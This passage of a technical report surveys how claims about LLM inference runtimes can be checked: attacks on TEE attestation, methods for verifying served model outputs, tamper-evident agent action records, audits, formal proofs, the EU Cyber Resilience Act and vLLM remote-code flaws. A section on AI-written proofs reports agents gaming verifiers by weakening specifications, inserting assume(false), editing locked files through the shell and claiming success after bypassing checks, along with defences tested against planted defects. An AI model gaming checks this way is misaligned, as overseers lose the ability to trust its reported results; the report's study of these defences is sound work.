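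Some of these attacks require physical access. *TEE.fail* describes an attack on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes and produced an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest trust level. Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as out of scope, according to the post, and AMD plans no firmware update.

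*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device, built from $159 of parts, that fits between the processor and a memory module and silently drops chosen writes. The processor later reads old data, which decrypts normally because the encryption doesn't check that memory contents are current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could start a virtual machine containing a backdoor and give it the measurement of a legitimate one. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the device.

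*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. When a server starts, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers diverted some of those writes, leaving part of the table blank, which let the hypervisor change the protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that they could then read and modify a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also gave a malicious machine the measurement of a harmless one. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, as well as a device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested the attack on one recent chip.

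VeriSMo's proof presumably no longer applies under this attack, because its description of the hardware assumes a working ownership table. The reasoning would still be correct, but that assumption would be false.

*SKYFALL* describes a side-channel attack, which recovers secrets from traces that a computation leaves in the processor. The researchers used it to extract a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. AMD has released low-level fixes for both Skyfall and Mior, but customers get them through server makers. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to send those makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December, so many servers probably still lack the fixes.

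Attestation therefore remains useful against an honest operator's mistakes and against intruders who control only part of a server. It is much weaker against a determined operator, who controls the BIOS and can open the case. This weakness is serious because protecting data from the operator is the main reason to use an enclave.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

A user can avoid relying on the chip by running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers, but even servers running the audited code often fail this test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same engine, produced 80 different answers even though the engine always chose the top-scoring token.

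The main reason is batching, because the number of requests processed together can affect rounding. Once rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, the rest of the answer diverges. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other requests can also affect which parts a token uses.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this variation by giving the same result whatever the size of the group. If the provider and the checker also use the same engine and type of GPU, they can require an exact match. These kernels are slower because the engine can no longer choose the fastest method for each group. The slowdown depends on the model, hardware and engine version, so a figure measured on one server does not reliably predict the slowdown on another.

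Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences instead. The provider and the checker share a random seed, which determines the noise gᵢ that the engine adds to each token's score ℓᵢ at temperature T:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

The engine outputs the token with the highest z. The checker recalculates these numbers and measures how far the provider's token falls below its own top choice:

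δ = z(checker's token) − z(provider's token).

Suppose the checker calculates 7.31 for "blue", 7.30 for "green" and 4.10 for "red". If the provider returned "green", δ, the gap from the highest score, is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it returned "red", δ is 3.21, which suggests a different model or a bug. In practice, over 98% of tokens match exactly. Averaging δ over 300 tokens detects weights compressed to four bits almost perfectly. The test is less sensitive when honest providers use different GPUs. For one Qwen model, normal variation between two GPU types made a temperature of 1.1 hard to distinguish from 1.0.

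The two sides must also draw random numbers the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Ollama draws no random number when its filters leave only one possible token. If a checker draws one anyway, its random numbers no longer match Ollama's for the rest of the answer, a problem vLLM doesn't have.

Anyone can spot-check an open-weight model by requesting answers at temperature 0 and rerunning the same prompts on their own copy of the weights. For a closed model, only the company and those it trusts with the weights can do this.

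### Checks that avoid a full rerun

Some methods require the provider to return a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues' version detects four-bit compression from only two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the correct model processed the text, not that the model generated it, so a provider could write any text it liked, run it through that model and return the resulting fingerprint.

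*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to turn the correct model's internal numbers into a short vector, and another to predict a label from that vector. The user calculates the expected label from the prompt and accepts the answer if the two labels match. Without further protection, a provider could search for a vector that gives the right label without running any LLM, and this search succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore adds a secret issued by a third-party platform. In the basic protocol, the vector depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so a provider could in principle process the prompt with the correct model and write the answer with a cheaper one.

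*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) spreads the checking over a network of computers. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all its tokens in one parallel pass instead of generating them one by one. Verifiers must submit randomly chosen internal numbers from the pass and commit to their results before seeing anyone else's, which stops them from skipping the work or copying. If a dishonest group controls one panel of verifiers, a user can appeal once to a new panel. The protocol needs an honest majority across the whole network, but not on every panel.

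*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider compute on a prompt it can't read. The user hides a few "sentinel" tokens in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with known values. Three sentinels can be placed in a 100-token prompt in 176,851 ways, so the provider can't realistically guess where they are. Honest variation between GPU runs changed the scores by at most 10.91 on the researchers' measure, while even one step of retraining changed them by at least 471. But a provider that drops one token at random has a 97% chance of keeping all three sentinels. Dropping a token saves the provider almost nothing, but it could reverse the answer if the lost word is "not".

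A zero-knowledge proof gives the strongest guarantee. The provider proves mathematically that it performed the specified computation, without revealing anything else, such as secret weights. Pal and colleagues say these proofs are still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the returned text. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all these measurements together, so the method adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers that still look unusual.

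| Method | Reported cost | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | One parallel pass, with three to five times the throughput of generating text | A trusted copy of the model; a shared seed unless the temperature is 0 |
| SVIP | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt | A platform that trains the check and keeps the secret |
| VeriLLM | About 1% of the original computation | An honest majority of verifiers |
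| Sentinel tokens | Three extra tokens, on top of a slow private computation | The privacy method and a trusted list of expected scores |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 803 seconds per pass for a model of 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights | Cryptography |
| API-TAIL | Under $0.16 in charges for 200 answers, plus a few minutes on a GPU | A trusted copy of the model |

VeriLLM's 1% figure is probably a favourable case. Wang and colleagues calculate it as prompt length divided by the combined length of prompt and answer, which is 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. If a parallel pass processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation, as Karvonen and colleagues report, one verifier would need roughly 20–33% of the original computation, and a panel of verifiers would need several times that.

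At 803 seconds per token, a zero-knowledge proof for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to generate. Such proofs are impractical for ordinary use, though a user can wait a long time for certainty about one important answer.

### Checking one answer in a hundred

A user can reduce the cost by checking a random sample. Suppose the provider alters 10% of its answers and the user checks 1%. The chance that a given answer is both altered and checked is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance of catching at least one altered answer in n requests is therefore

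1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance of detection is about 63% for 1,000 requests and 99% for 5,000, although the user checks only about 50 of the 5,000 answers. The calculation assumes that the check never makes a mistake and that the provider can't tell which answers the user will check. Standard benchmark questions are a poor choice for these checks because a provider can recognise them and use the correct model only for those.

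Sampling works well against a provider that cuts costs every day. But if an attacker alters a single important answer, a user who checks 1% of answers has only a 1% chance of catching it.

Real checks also raise false alarms. SVIP wrongly rejects an average of 3.49% of honest answers and accepts up to 3% of those from a substitute model. In 50 checks, an honest provider would fail about 1.7 times on average, and one that substitutes 10% of its answers would fail about 6.4 times. A user who raises an alarm at five failures has about a 3% chance of accusing an honest provider and a 79% chance of catching the dishonest one, compared with 99% if the checks made no errors. Sun and colleagues calculate that 30 checks make both kinds of error very rare, but only for a provider that substitutes the model every time.

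Text alone gives an even weaker signal. If a provider substitutes 10% of 200 answers, a perfect check of all 200 would almost certainly catch it. In the main tests of *API-TAIL*, the chance of detection ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the models and settings. It was zero in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest service tested, so an alarm is reasonable grounds for a closer check.

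### Records of what an agent did

Checking the model's output can confirm that an agent's model requested a particular tool call, but not what the agent runtime did next. To verify what the runtime did, an outsider needs a record that nobody can later change without being detected.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose such a record. Each task starts with a contract stating who authorised it, what the agent may do and for how long. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny each proposed action. A separate component carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder signs each event and includes the hash of the previous one. A validator then checks five conditions:

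- A valid approval of the contract comes before any action.
- Every action has its own approval, and that approval covers it.
- No action with an effect follows from a denied request.
- Every signature and hash in the chain is correct.
- The stored inputs, policy and tool versions match those in the record, so that someone can replay the task.

Suppose an agent may look up share prices but not trade. It retrieves the prices and then asks to place an order, but the gateway denies the request. If someone later edits the recorded prices, their hash no longer matches. If the runtime places the order anyway and records it, the third condition fails. But if it places the order without recording it, all five conditions still hold, and the record shows no sign of the violation.

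The guarantee therefore assumes that the record is complete. Rhodes and Kang show that it is complete if only the component that carries out actions has the passwords and keys needed to change anything. This condition is complete mediation again, which is hard to achieve in a runtime like OpenClaw. A shell command on the host can use any password its process can read, and the recorder would capture the command but not necessarily everything it did.

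Users must also be able to trust the recorder, because anyone with its signing key can write a false history from the beginning. The operator is in effect vouching for itself unless the recorder runs in an attested enclave or belongs to someone else. Rhodes and Kang also point out that the system limits the model to the actions in the contract even after a prompt injection, but doesn't prevent the injection.

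In the researchers' prototype, which runs on one machine, recording adds only about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to a batch of simultaneous tasks. A record of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes. In tests, the prototype's checks rejected the altered records and the attempts to bypass the gateway. An auditor who suspects a missing action can compare the record with one that the operator doesn't control, such as the broker's own list of orders.

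## Who is able to check these claims, and who does?

Those who could check an LLM runtime differ in what they can see, what they can afford and their reasons for checking. For example, anyone can recheck a published proof on their own computer, but only a cloud company can inspect the network behind its servers.

| Checker | Access | Skill and money | Incentive | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
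| Maintainers | Source code, private flaw reports | Expert time, often unpaid | Users' trust | Every change before release |
| Volunteer researchers | Public source code | Weeks or months of skilled work | Reputation, bounties | Whether a particular attack works |
| Audit firms and the funds that hire them | Source code, help from maintainers | Weeks of specialists' pay | Fees for the firm, safer shared software for the fund | One version, within an agreed scope |
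| Distributors such as Red Hat | Source code, their own build systems | Permanent security staff | Paying customers | Whether the packages they ship include known fixes |
| Cloud hosts | Hardware, network, live settings | Staff and test machines | Sales, liability | What is running, and how it is connected |
| Government bodies | Public records, documents they can demand | Public money | Public safety | Paperwork, and code if they pay for an audit |
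| Ordinary operators | Their own settings and logs | A few hours, little programming | Their own data | Whether the permissions suit the job |
| AI systems | Whatever their owners supply | Computing time | Their owners' | Large amounts of code, and proofs |

### Maintainers

Maintainers are well placed to check a claim because they see changes before release and read flaw reports that are still private, but they are short of time. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) by 26 August 2026, about nine months after it began, which is almost 300 a day. A post on OpenClaw's website says that most of its maintainers have day jobs, and that automated tools such as CodeQL, Semgrep and Codex Security catch weak changes before they enter the code. Employers sometimes lend staff.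 In *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw*, for example, Jesse describes being an Atlassian security engineer whose entire job is now to maintain OpenClaw.

Finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek_OSTIF offered vLLM a free review on behalf of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits of open-source software. A maintainer welcomed the offer but said the project most needed people to fix issues. OSTIF agreed to help with the backlog too.

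Maintainers also decide what counts as a vulnerability. The copy of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* that Debian distributes requires a working demonstration of each flaw and excludes server bugs that only make the service unavailable. This saves time, but an operator who needs the server to stay up can't rely on the project's advisories for warning of such bugs.

### Researchers who look for flaws

Outside researchers can check these claims with just the public code and a computer, but the work takes skill and a lot of time. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* says its audit of llama.cpp, which found the ten flaws described earlier, took months. Specialists are sometimes quicker. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* mentions an engineer who found two remotely accessible memory flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server during their first month at the firm.

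Cyera sells security products, so its researchers draw a salary. Volunteers may earn a bounty, but many reports earn nothing. Reviewers on the bounty site huntr marked three of five vLLM reports from late March 2026 as "not applicable" and the other two as duplicates. Bounties reward only the discovery of flaws, so someone who spends a month confirming that vLLM never runs a model's code without permission has nothing to submit.

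### AI systems that report flaws

AISLE, a company that develops an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, used it on OpenClaw for about two weeks. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* (Fort, mid-February 2026) reported that the system had found the flaws described in 15 of the project's first 73 advisories. One of the 15 was critical, nine were high-severity and five were moderate. The critical flaw was in a voice-call extension that accepted callers with no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools.

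Fort is a co-founder of AISLE, and the post advertises its product. Outsiders can still check his count of the credits, because the advisories are public. They can't easily tell how much of the work the AI did alone, since the advisories name three people as reporters or analysts. Fort's count also shows dozens of credits for other finders, which fits poorly with Suwansathit and colleagues' statement that the first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit.

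flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) criticizes later advisories, noting that 39 appeared on a single day, 17 April. A GitHub account created eight days earlier, with no other public activity, was credited as a "tool" on 20 advisories. The post concludes that one person with one automated tool produced most of the April batch, and that an account called KeenSecurityLab was a placeholder. Both conclusions are inferences, and the second is doubtful because the Chinese company Tencent has long had a research group called Keen Security Lab. Even if one person did produce most of the batch, the flaws could all be real, but the number of names on a project's advisories would overstate how many people had independently examined it.

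AI-generated reports also take up maintainers' time. OpenClaw's security policy cites the volume of AI scanner findings and gives low priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, a demonstrated impact or a suggested fix. Woeste (2026), writing for OSTIF, says maintainers already had too little support when these reports began to arrive. One response is to submit fixes along with the reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues across several open-source projects, with 19 of the issues already fixed.

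AI also speeds up expert methods. Trail of Bits says that GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in one day, work that used to take skilled researchers weeks.

### What paid audits have covered

In a paid audit, specialists examine an agreed target for a fixed amount of time. Most of the work in two of the published reviews below dates from before 2025, and the code they describe has since changed.

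| Target | When | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors library | 20–24 March 2023 | Two person-weeks | 10, none of high severity |
| 25 AI projects, including llama.cpp and Ollama | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Four hours of manual code review per project | 10 vulnerabilities specific to AI |
| ExecuTorch, an inference runtime for phones and other small devices | 12 January to 11 February 2026 | Nine engineer-weeks | 42, eight of high severity |

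Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren examined one commit of ExecuTorch for the firm Trail of Bits (*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, 2026). OSTIF arranged the audit with support from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. Of the 42 findings, 32 concerned missing or weak checks on data from model files. One check had its inequality reversed, but the most common mistake was a test of the form "offset + size ≤ limit", where the sum can overflow and wrap around to a value small enough to pass.

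Fuzzing found 23 of the 42, using what the auditors call a relatively simple test. The auditors also wrote five search rules for recurring mistakes, which found 26 more places with similar errors. The report includes the fuzz test and the rules, so outsiders can rerun that part of the work.

The ExecuTorch auditors did not examine the Android and iOS layers or several hardware backends, and they did not cover every operator. They say they are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain, and they advise developers not to load untrusted models until validation improves. The final report also includes a review of the maintainers' fixes. ExecuTorch has therefore had a security audit, but anyone who took that to mean malicious models were safe to load would be badly misled.

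EleutherAI's announcement of the safetensors audit, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, has a similar problem, because its title gives the sponsors' view. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, rated the library strong on memory safety but weak on arithmetic and data handling. They found that an attacker could append data to a valid file, so that two programs might load different models from it. They also considered the format's written description too incomplete to settle which files were valid, a question that anyone who wanted to prove a parser correct would have had to answer first.

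Korczynski and Korczynski, of the audit firm Ada Logics, carried out the 25-project review and found that 19 projects ran no security scanners on their code and 16 had no policy for reporting vulnerabilities. They added fuzzing to one project written in a memory-unsafe language and found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. They did not attribute findings to particular projects, so a llama.cpp user can't tell which ones applied to llama.cpp. They also found no sign of earlier security work on the 12 projects with no recent CVEs, so the lack of CVEs may only mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities.

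Audits of this kind are still scarce. OSTIF published 24 in 2025, across all kinds of open-source software, with money from ten funders. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) page links to a more recent audit of OpenClaw for OpenAI, dated September 2026, but the listing doesn't give its scope or results.

### Distributors, cloud hosts and governments

Distributors such as Red Hat compile open-source programs and sell support for them. They know which version each package contains and can rebuild it with a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746*, a record of a vLLM flaw, links to at least three Red Hat notices about corrected packages. It also links to an advisory from the security firm X41 about Starlette, a Python web library. A distributor can trace a flaw through such dependencies once for all its customers. Those customers mostly pay for prompt fixes, so the distributor has less reason to prove that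 no flaws remain.

Cloud hosts can check things that nobody else can see. vLLM's security guide says that traffic between machines in the same deployment is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. A customer can't inspect that network, and remote attestation identifies the software on a machine but not everything the machine is connected to. A host can let an outside firm inspect its systems. The Trail of Bits page also links to a September 2026 audit of Google's Private AI Compute.

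Government bodies mostly pass on information or pay others to check. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL) republishes vulnerability data from open sources, and its *CVE-2026-25960* carries a notice that the centre doesn't guarantee the data's accuracy or completeness. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has funded audits through OSTIF. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find flaws, and OSTIF helps verify and disclose the results.

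### What an operator can review without reading code

Operators can do some of the most valuable checks in minutes, such as testing whether a stranger on the internet can reach their agent. SecurityWeek cites a scan that found 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet on 31 January 2026. SecurityWeek also describes SecureClaw, a free tool from the security company Adversa AI that operators can use to check their own installations. *OpenClaw Security Report*, from the security firm CertiK, recommends that operators accept connections only from the same machine, require authentication and run the agent under a restricted account.

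Permissions are harder to check because they depend on what the agent is for. NVIDIA's agent runtime, OpenShell, keeps them in a text file with headings such as `filesystem_policy` and `network_policies`. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies that compliance teams* (2026) says a reviewer can read this file without understanding containers or operating systems.

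Suppose a policy file lets an agent that summarises reports read `/srv/reports` and connect to GitHub. A finance manager may know that the folder also contains salary records, which a programmer reviewing the code probably wouldn't know. The manager can also ask why the agent needs GitHub. When the policy changes, the manager can compare the old and new files and see who approved the change.

A manager can't tell from OpenShell's permissions file whether OpenShell enforces it. NVIDIA says the file contains every permission, with no hidden defaults elsewhere. Only evidence about the code could support this claim of complete mediation. NVIDIA develops OpenShell and recommends it to buyers, so an operator should treat this as a vendor's claim. The code is public, so a technical colleague or hired auditor can at least test the claim.

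The manager can personally run one crude test by asking the agent to open a harmless file outside the permitted folders, then checking the log for a refusal. A refusal shows only that this route to that file was blocked, but the test would reveal a policy that someone forgot to switch on.

### Writing a proof, rechecking it and judging its statement

Writing a proof may take an expert months or an AI system millions of tokens, but others can recheck it by running a program, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Someone must then decide whether the proved statement is the one users need.

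*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies rechecking to z3, the solver used by Verus, the tool behind the VeriSMo proof. When z3 reports that nothing breaks a program, the user has no evidence to inspect, and z3 has sometimes been wrong. Philipp had AI agents extend z3 to record each step of its reasoning, which small, verified programs then check. These checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages in about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus originally took. The packages were the project's own, so other code may use features that the checkers don't support.

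Even a proof checker can have bugs. Philipp found a checker that accepted an empty argument as a proof. This is a good reason to use two independently written checkers.

Judging the statement that a proof establishes is harder to automate than checking the proof. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses the proofs that Anthropic and Theorem announced for 239 entry points. Each proof covers only the sequence of calls in one fuzz test, so it guarantees nothing for a program that calls the library in a different order. *Pre-QED* warns that a "verified" label on such a library can create false confidence, and that the problem will probably grow as proofs become easier to produce.

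A program can satisfy its specification and still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software in which the prover accepted an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a key-derivation routine that had parts in the wrong order. Checking against known test values, testing with other software and having people review the specifications can catch such errors.

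A draft standard for agent security, OSSASAI, contains a small example of its own. It sensibly asks developers for their TLA+ models, the bounds, the logs and a deliberately broken model that should fail. But the rule in its sample broken model is

for every session s, if s exists, then TRUE.

This rule holds in every possible state, so a model checker can never find a violation, and someone has to read the rule to notice the problem. The accompanying script also accepts any output that contains "Error:", so a typo that stopped the model from running could count as a successful detection.

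### Proofs by AI authors who may cheat

An AI system rewarded for passing a verifier may find an easier way to pass than writing a correct proof. It can weaken the specification until it is trivial, or insert a command such as `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept anything that follows. Philipp cites earlier projects in which models did this. *The Prover Is the Judge* also reports an agent that got around a weak check and then claimed success.

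In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The main defences were:

- a lock on each specification after its review
- a scanner that compares every bypass in the code with a list of permitted ones
- a separate agent that reruns all the checks from a clean start

To measure these defences, Philipp planted 61 defects of known kinds and counted how many got through.

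| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 | Not rerun |
| Error in the translation from program to solver | 39 | 0 | Not rerun |
| Edit to a locked specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden bypass in the code | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

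The checks on proofs and translation stopped all 44 attacks against them, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the surrounding process succeeded. The lock blocked editing tools, for example, but not a shell command that rewrote the same file. The scanner missed a bypass split across two lines. One change to the printing code made a verified checker report "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected.

The zeros in the last column show only that the repaired defences stop these 17 defects. All the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that used an unguarded program could alter both a specification and the record that protects it. It would be safer to keep the specifications on a machine that the agents can't write to. Philipp's reviewing agents mostly used the same model as the writing agents, so they may miss the same errors.

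*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified software, similarly marks the regions an agent may edit and rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) shows a problem with locking every specification. In an early run, the agent could not change its own internal specifications, and at least two turned out to be false and therefore impossible to prove. The project then let the agent correct them but kept the code, the promises to outside users and the trusted library fixed. This seems the better rule, because users rely on those promises and don't need to review every intermediate step.

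AI-written models for model checking need the same scrutiny. *Specula* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote TLA+ models that reproduced known bugs in five real systems. It also reports that such models often omit important behaviour and include states the real system never reaches. Agents asked for invariants tend to give the textbook ones, even where the program deliberately departs from the textbook.

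### A proof that outsiders must ask for

This division of labour works only if outsiders have the files. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for an agent's long-term memory, the part of OpenClaw where a planted instruction could persist after the page it came from is gone. The guard hides the text of untrusted memories from the main agent until a person or a checking model confirms the exact value. *PerMIT* proves that every argument sent to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. The single-user part of the proof is machine-checked in Lean.

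The paper includes the written proofs, and Jiang and colleagues promise to release the Lean files on formal publication. Until then, outsiders who want to repeat the check have to request the files from them. The result is still more credible than a bare assertion, and easier to check than OpenClaw's models, whose location is no longer public. *Pre-QED* is more open and publishes its statements as challenges that anyone can attempt with their own prover.

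The details of the theorem are easy to miss, and an outsider would need the Lean files to confirm that the checked theorem has the same assumptions as the printed one. The paper openly states that the theorem assumes the runtime labels each memory with its true source, never changes a stored entry and displays values faithfully. It also states that a confirmation remains valid for later calls, so if a user confirms an email address for one message, the agent may use that address again for another message with different contents.

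### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices on the EU market, gives some of these checkers legal duties. It distinguishes manufacturers, which sell products under their own names, from open-source stewards. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) contrasts manufacturers with open-source developers who accept donations and make no profit. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes a steward as an organisation, such as a foundation or company, that supports a project without directly commercialising it.

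The foundation that Fort says will run OpenClaw could therefore be a steward. A company that sells a device containing llama.cpp would probably be a manufacturer, while a volunteer who occasionally submits a patch is neither. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that some projects have no steward.

| | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Document a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities | Meet the Act's security requirements, assess risks and handle vulnerabilities |
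| Evidence | The policy, which authorities can ask to see | Technical documentation, including a risk assessment, a list of software components and test reports |
| Administrative fines | None | Yes |

Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) say that reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and that most other duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026 is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to consult it.

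Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires open-source software stewards to document their policy "in a verifiable manner", according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). An authority can therefore verify that a policy exists and what it covers, but the article sets no test for any property of the code. The Act does not require a proof, a model that outsiders can rerun or a remote attestation report. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that stewards face no administrative fines for noncompliance.

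Manufacturers have to test their products regularly and keep the reports in a file for the authorities. A proof or a fuzzing campaign could be part of that file, but so could a much weaker test. Manufacturers generally don't have to publish the file. The main exception is for open-source products on the Act's list of "important" products, whose manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment if they publish it. The list doesn't name inference engines.

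Article 25 lets the Commission create voluntary "security attestation" programmes for open-source software. An attestation here is an assessment against the Act's requirements, not a signed hardware report. A programme could require the exact version, commands and expected results so that anyone could repeat the check, but Article 25 doesn't make this mandatory.

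## What happens to a guarantee when the runtime gains features?

A security claim applies to one version of the code, and runtimes change quickly. vLLM went from version 0.14 to 0.32 between January and October 2026, or about one release every two weeks. The ExecuTorch audit took a month, so an equally long audit of vLLM would be about two releases behind by the time it finished.

After a new release, the old result still holds for the version it described, but people start installing code that it doesn't cover. How much of the result still applies to the new version depends on what the new features affect. The best-documented example is the claim that vLLM runs no code shipped with a model unless the operator sets `--trust-remote-code`.

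### Four ways around one permission

A model repository's `config.json` file describes the model. Its `auto_map` entry can name a Python class to load from the same repository or another one. vLLM is supposed to load that class only with the operator's permission. Between December 2025 and June 2026, advisories disclosed four flaws in this protection.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Feature that opened the path | Fix |
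|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration class (CVE-2025-66448) | Before 0.11.1 | Support for Nemotron Nano VL, a model that reads images and text | Changed how vLLM resolves `auto_map` when loading a configuration |
| Start-up (CVE-2026-22807) | 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 | Support for models that run through the Transformers library | Made the start-up code consult the permission |
| Hardcoded permission (CVE-2026-27893) | 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 | Files for two more models, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 | Use the operator's setting instead of a fixed "true" |
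| Assertion (CVE-2026-41523) | Before 0.22.0 | Models that name their own activation function | Replaced the assertion with an ordinary test |

Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* reproduces the advisory for the configuration-class flaw. The class split the `auto_map` entry into a repository name and a class name, then downloaded the code and ran it without checking the permission. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a malicious one, so an operator who inspected the first repository could have found nothing wrong. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* gives 0.11.1 as the first fixed version.

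That fix covered configuration loading, but vLLM also reads `auto_map` when it works out which class implements a model. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that this step ran the code behind every entry, whether or not this was permitted. The code ran as the server started, so the attacker needed no API access.

The hardcoded permission was in files that describe particular models. According to OSV, the NemotronVL file passed "true" when it built the part of the model that handles images, and the Kimi file did the same when it loaded an image processor. Both files called functions in the Transformers library that check the permission, but the value passed to them was always "true". A developer adding a model that needs custom code presumably finds that it loads with "true" and fails without it.

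The assertion flaw was in how vLLM loads activation functions, the simple formulas, such as sigmoid, that a network applies to its numbers. Some models name their activation function in `config.json`, and vLLM imports whatever has that name. vuln.today's *vLLM CVE-2026-41523* (2026), a copy of the advisory with added analysis, shows that the only safeguard was a Python `assert` statement requiring the name to begin with `torch.nn.modules.`. Python removes `assert` statements in optimised mode, so servers running in that mode had no safeguard. The flaw applied only when the model was a cross-encoder, a type that scores pairs of texts.

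The import function shown in the advisory downloads nothing and loads code that Python can already find on the machine. A specification that covered only code from the model's repository might therefore have missed this flaw, but the broader property that a model's configuration can't start code without permission includes it.

According to these records, version 0.11.0 contained all four flaws, and no release from 0.10.1 until 0.22.0 upheld the broader property in every configuration. New features opened the paths, but the repairs were also misleading, because after each one an operator could reasonably have believed that the permission now worked.

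### A fifth number for the same flaw

CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly a second number for the hardcoded permission failure. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes a "true" value hardcoded in the same two files, `nemotron_vl.py` and `kimi_k25.py`, and lists the same two incomplete fixes.

The dates suggest how this happened. Vulners' *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) dates the report on the bounty site huntr to 20 February 2026. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-27893 four days later and published it at 23:56 UTC on 26 March, according to MITRE's record of the flaw (2026). huntr had reserved its own number less than five minutes before GitHub published, and released it in May without marking it as a duplicate.

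The flaw has duplicate records. GitHub's lists it as fixed in version 0.18.0, while huntr's lists every version up to "latest" as affected. A scanner using huntr's record could therefore report a repaired server as vulnerable. huntr also mislabelled the flaw as path traversal.

### Is there one check that would have caught all four?

A project can enforce some rules by scanning its source code before accepting a change. Other rules need a test that loads a model. The table compares four candidate rules.

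| Rule | Configuration class | Start-up | Hardcoded permission | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM loads code from repositories only through one function of its own, which checks the permission | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No file contains `trust_remote_code=True` | No | No | Yes | No |
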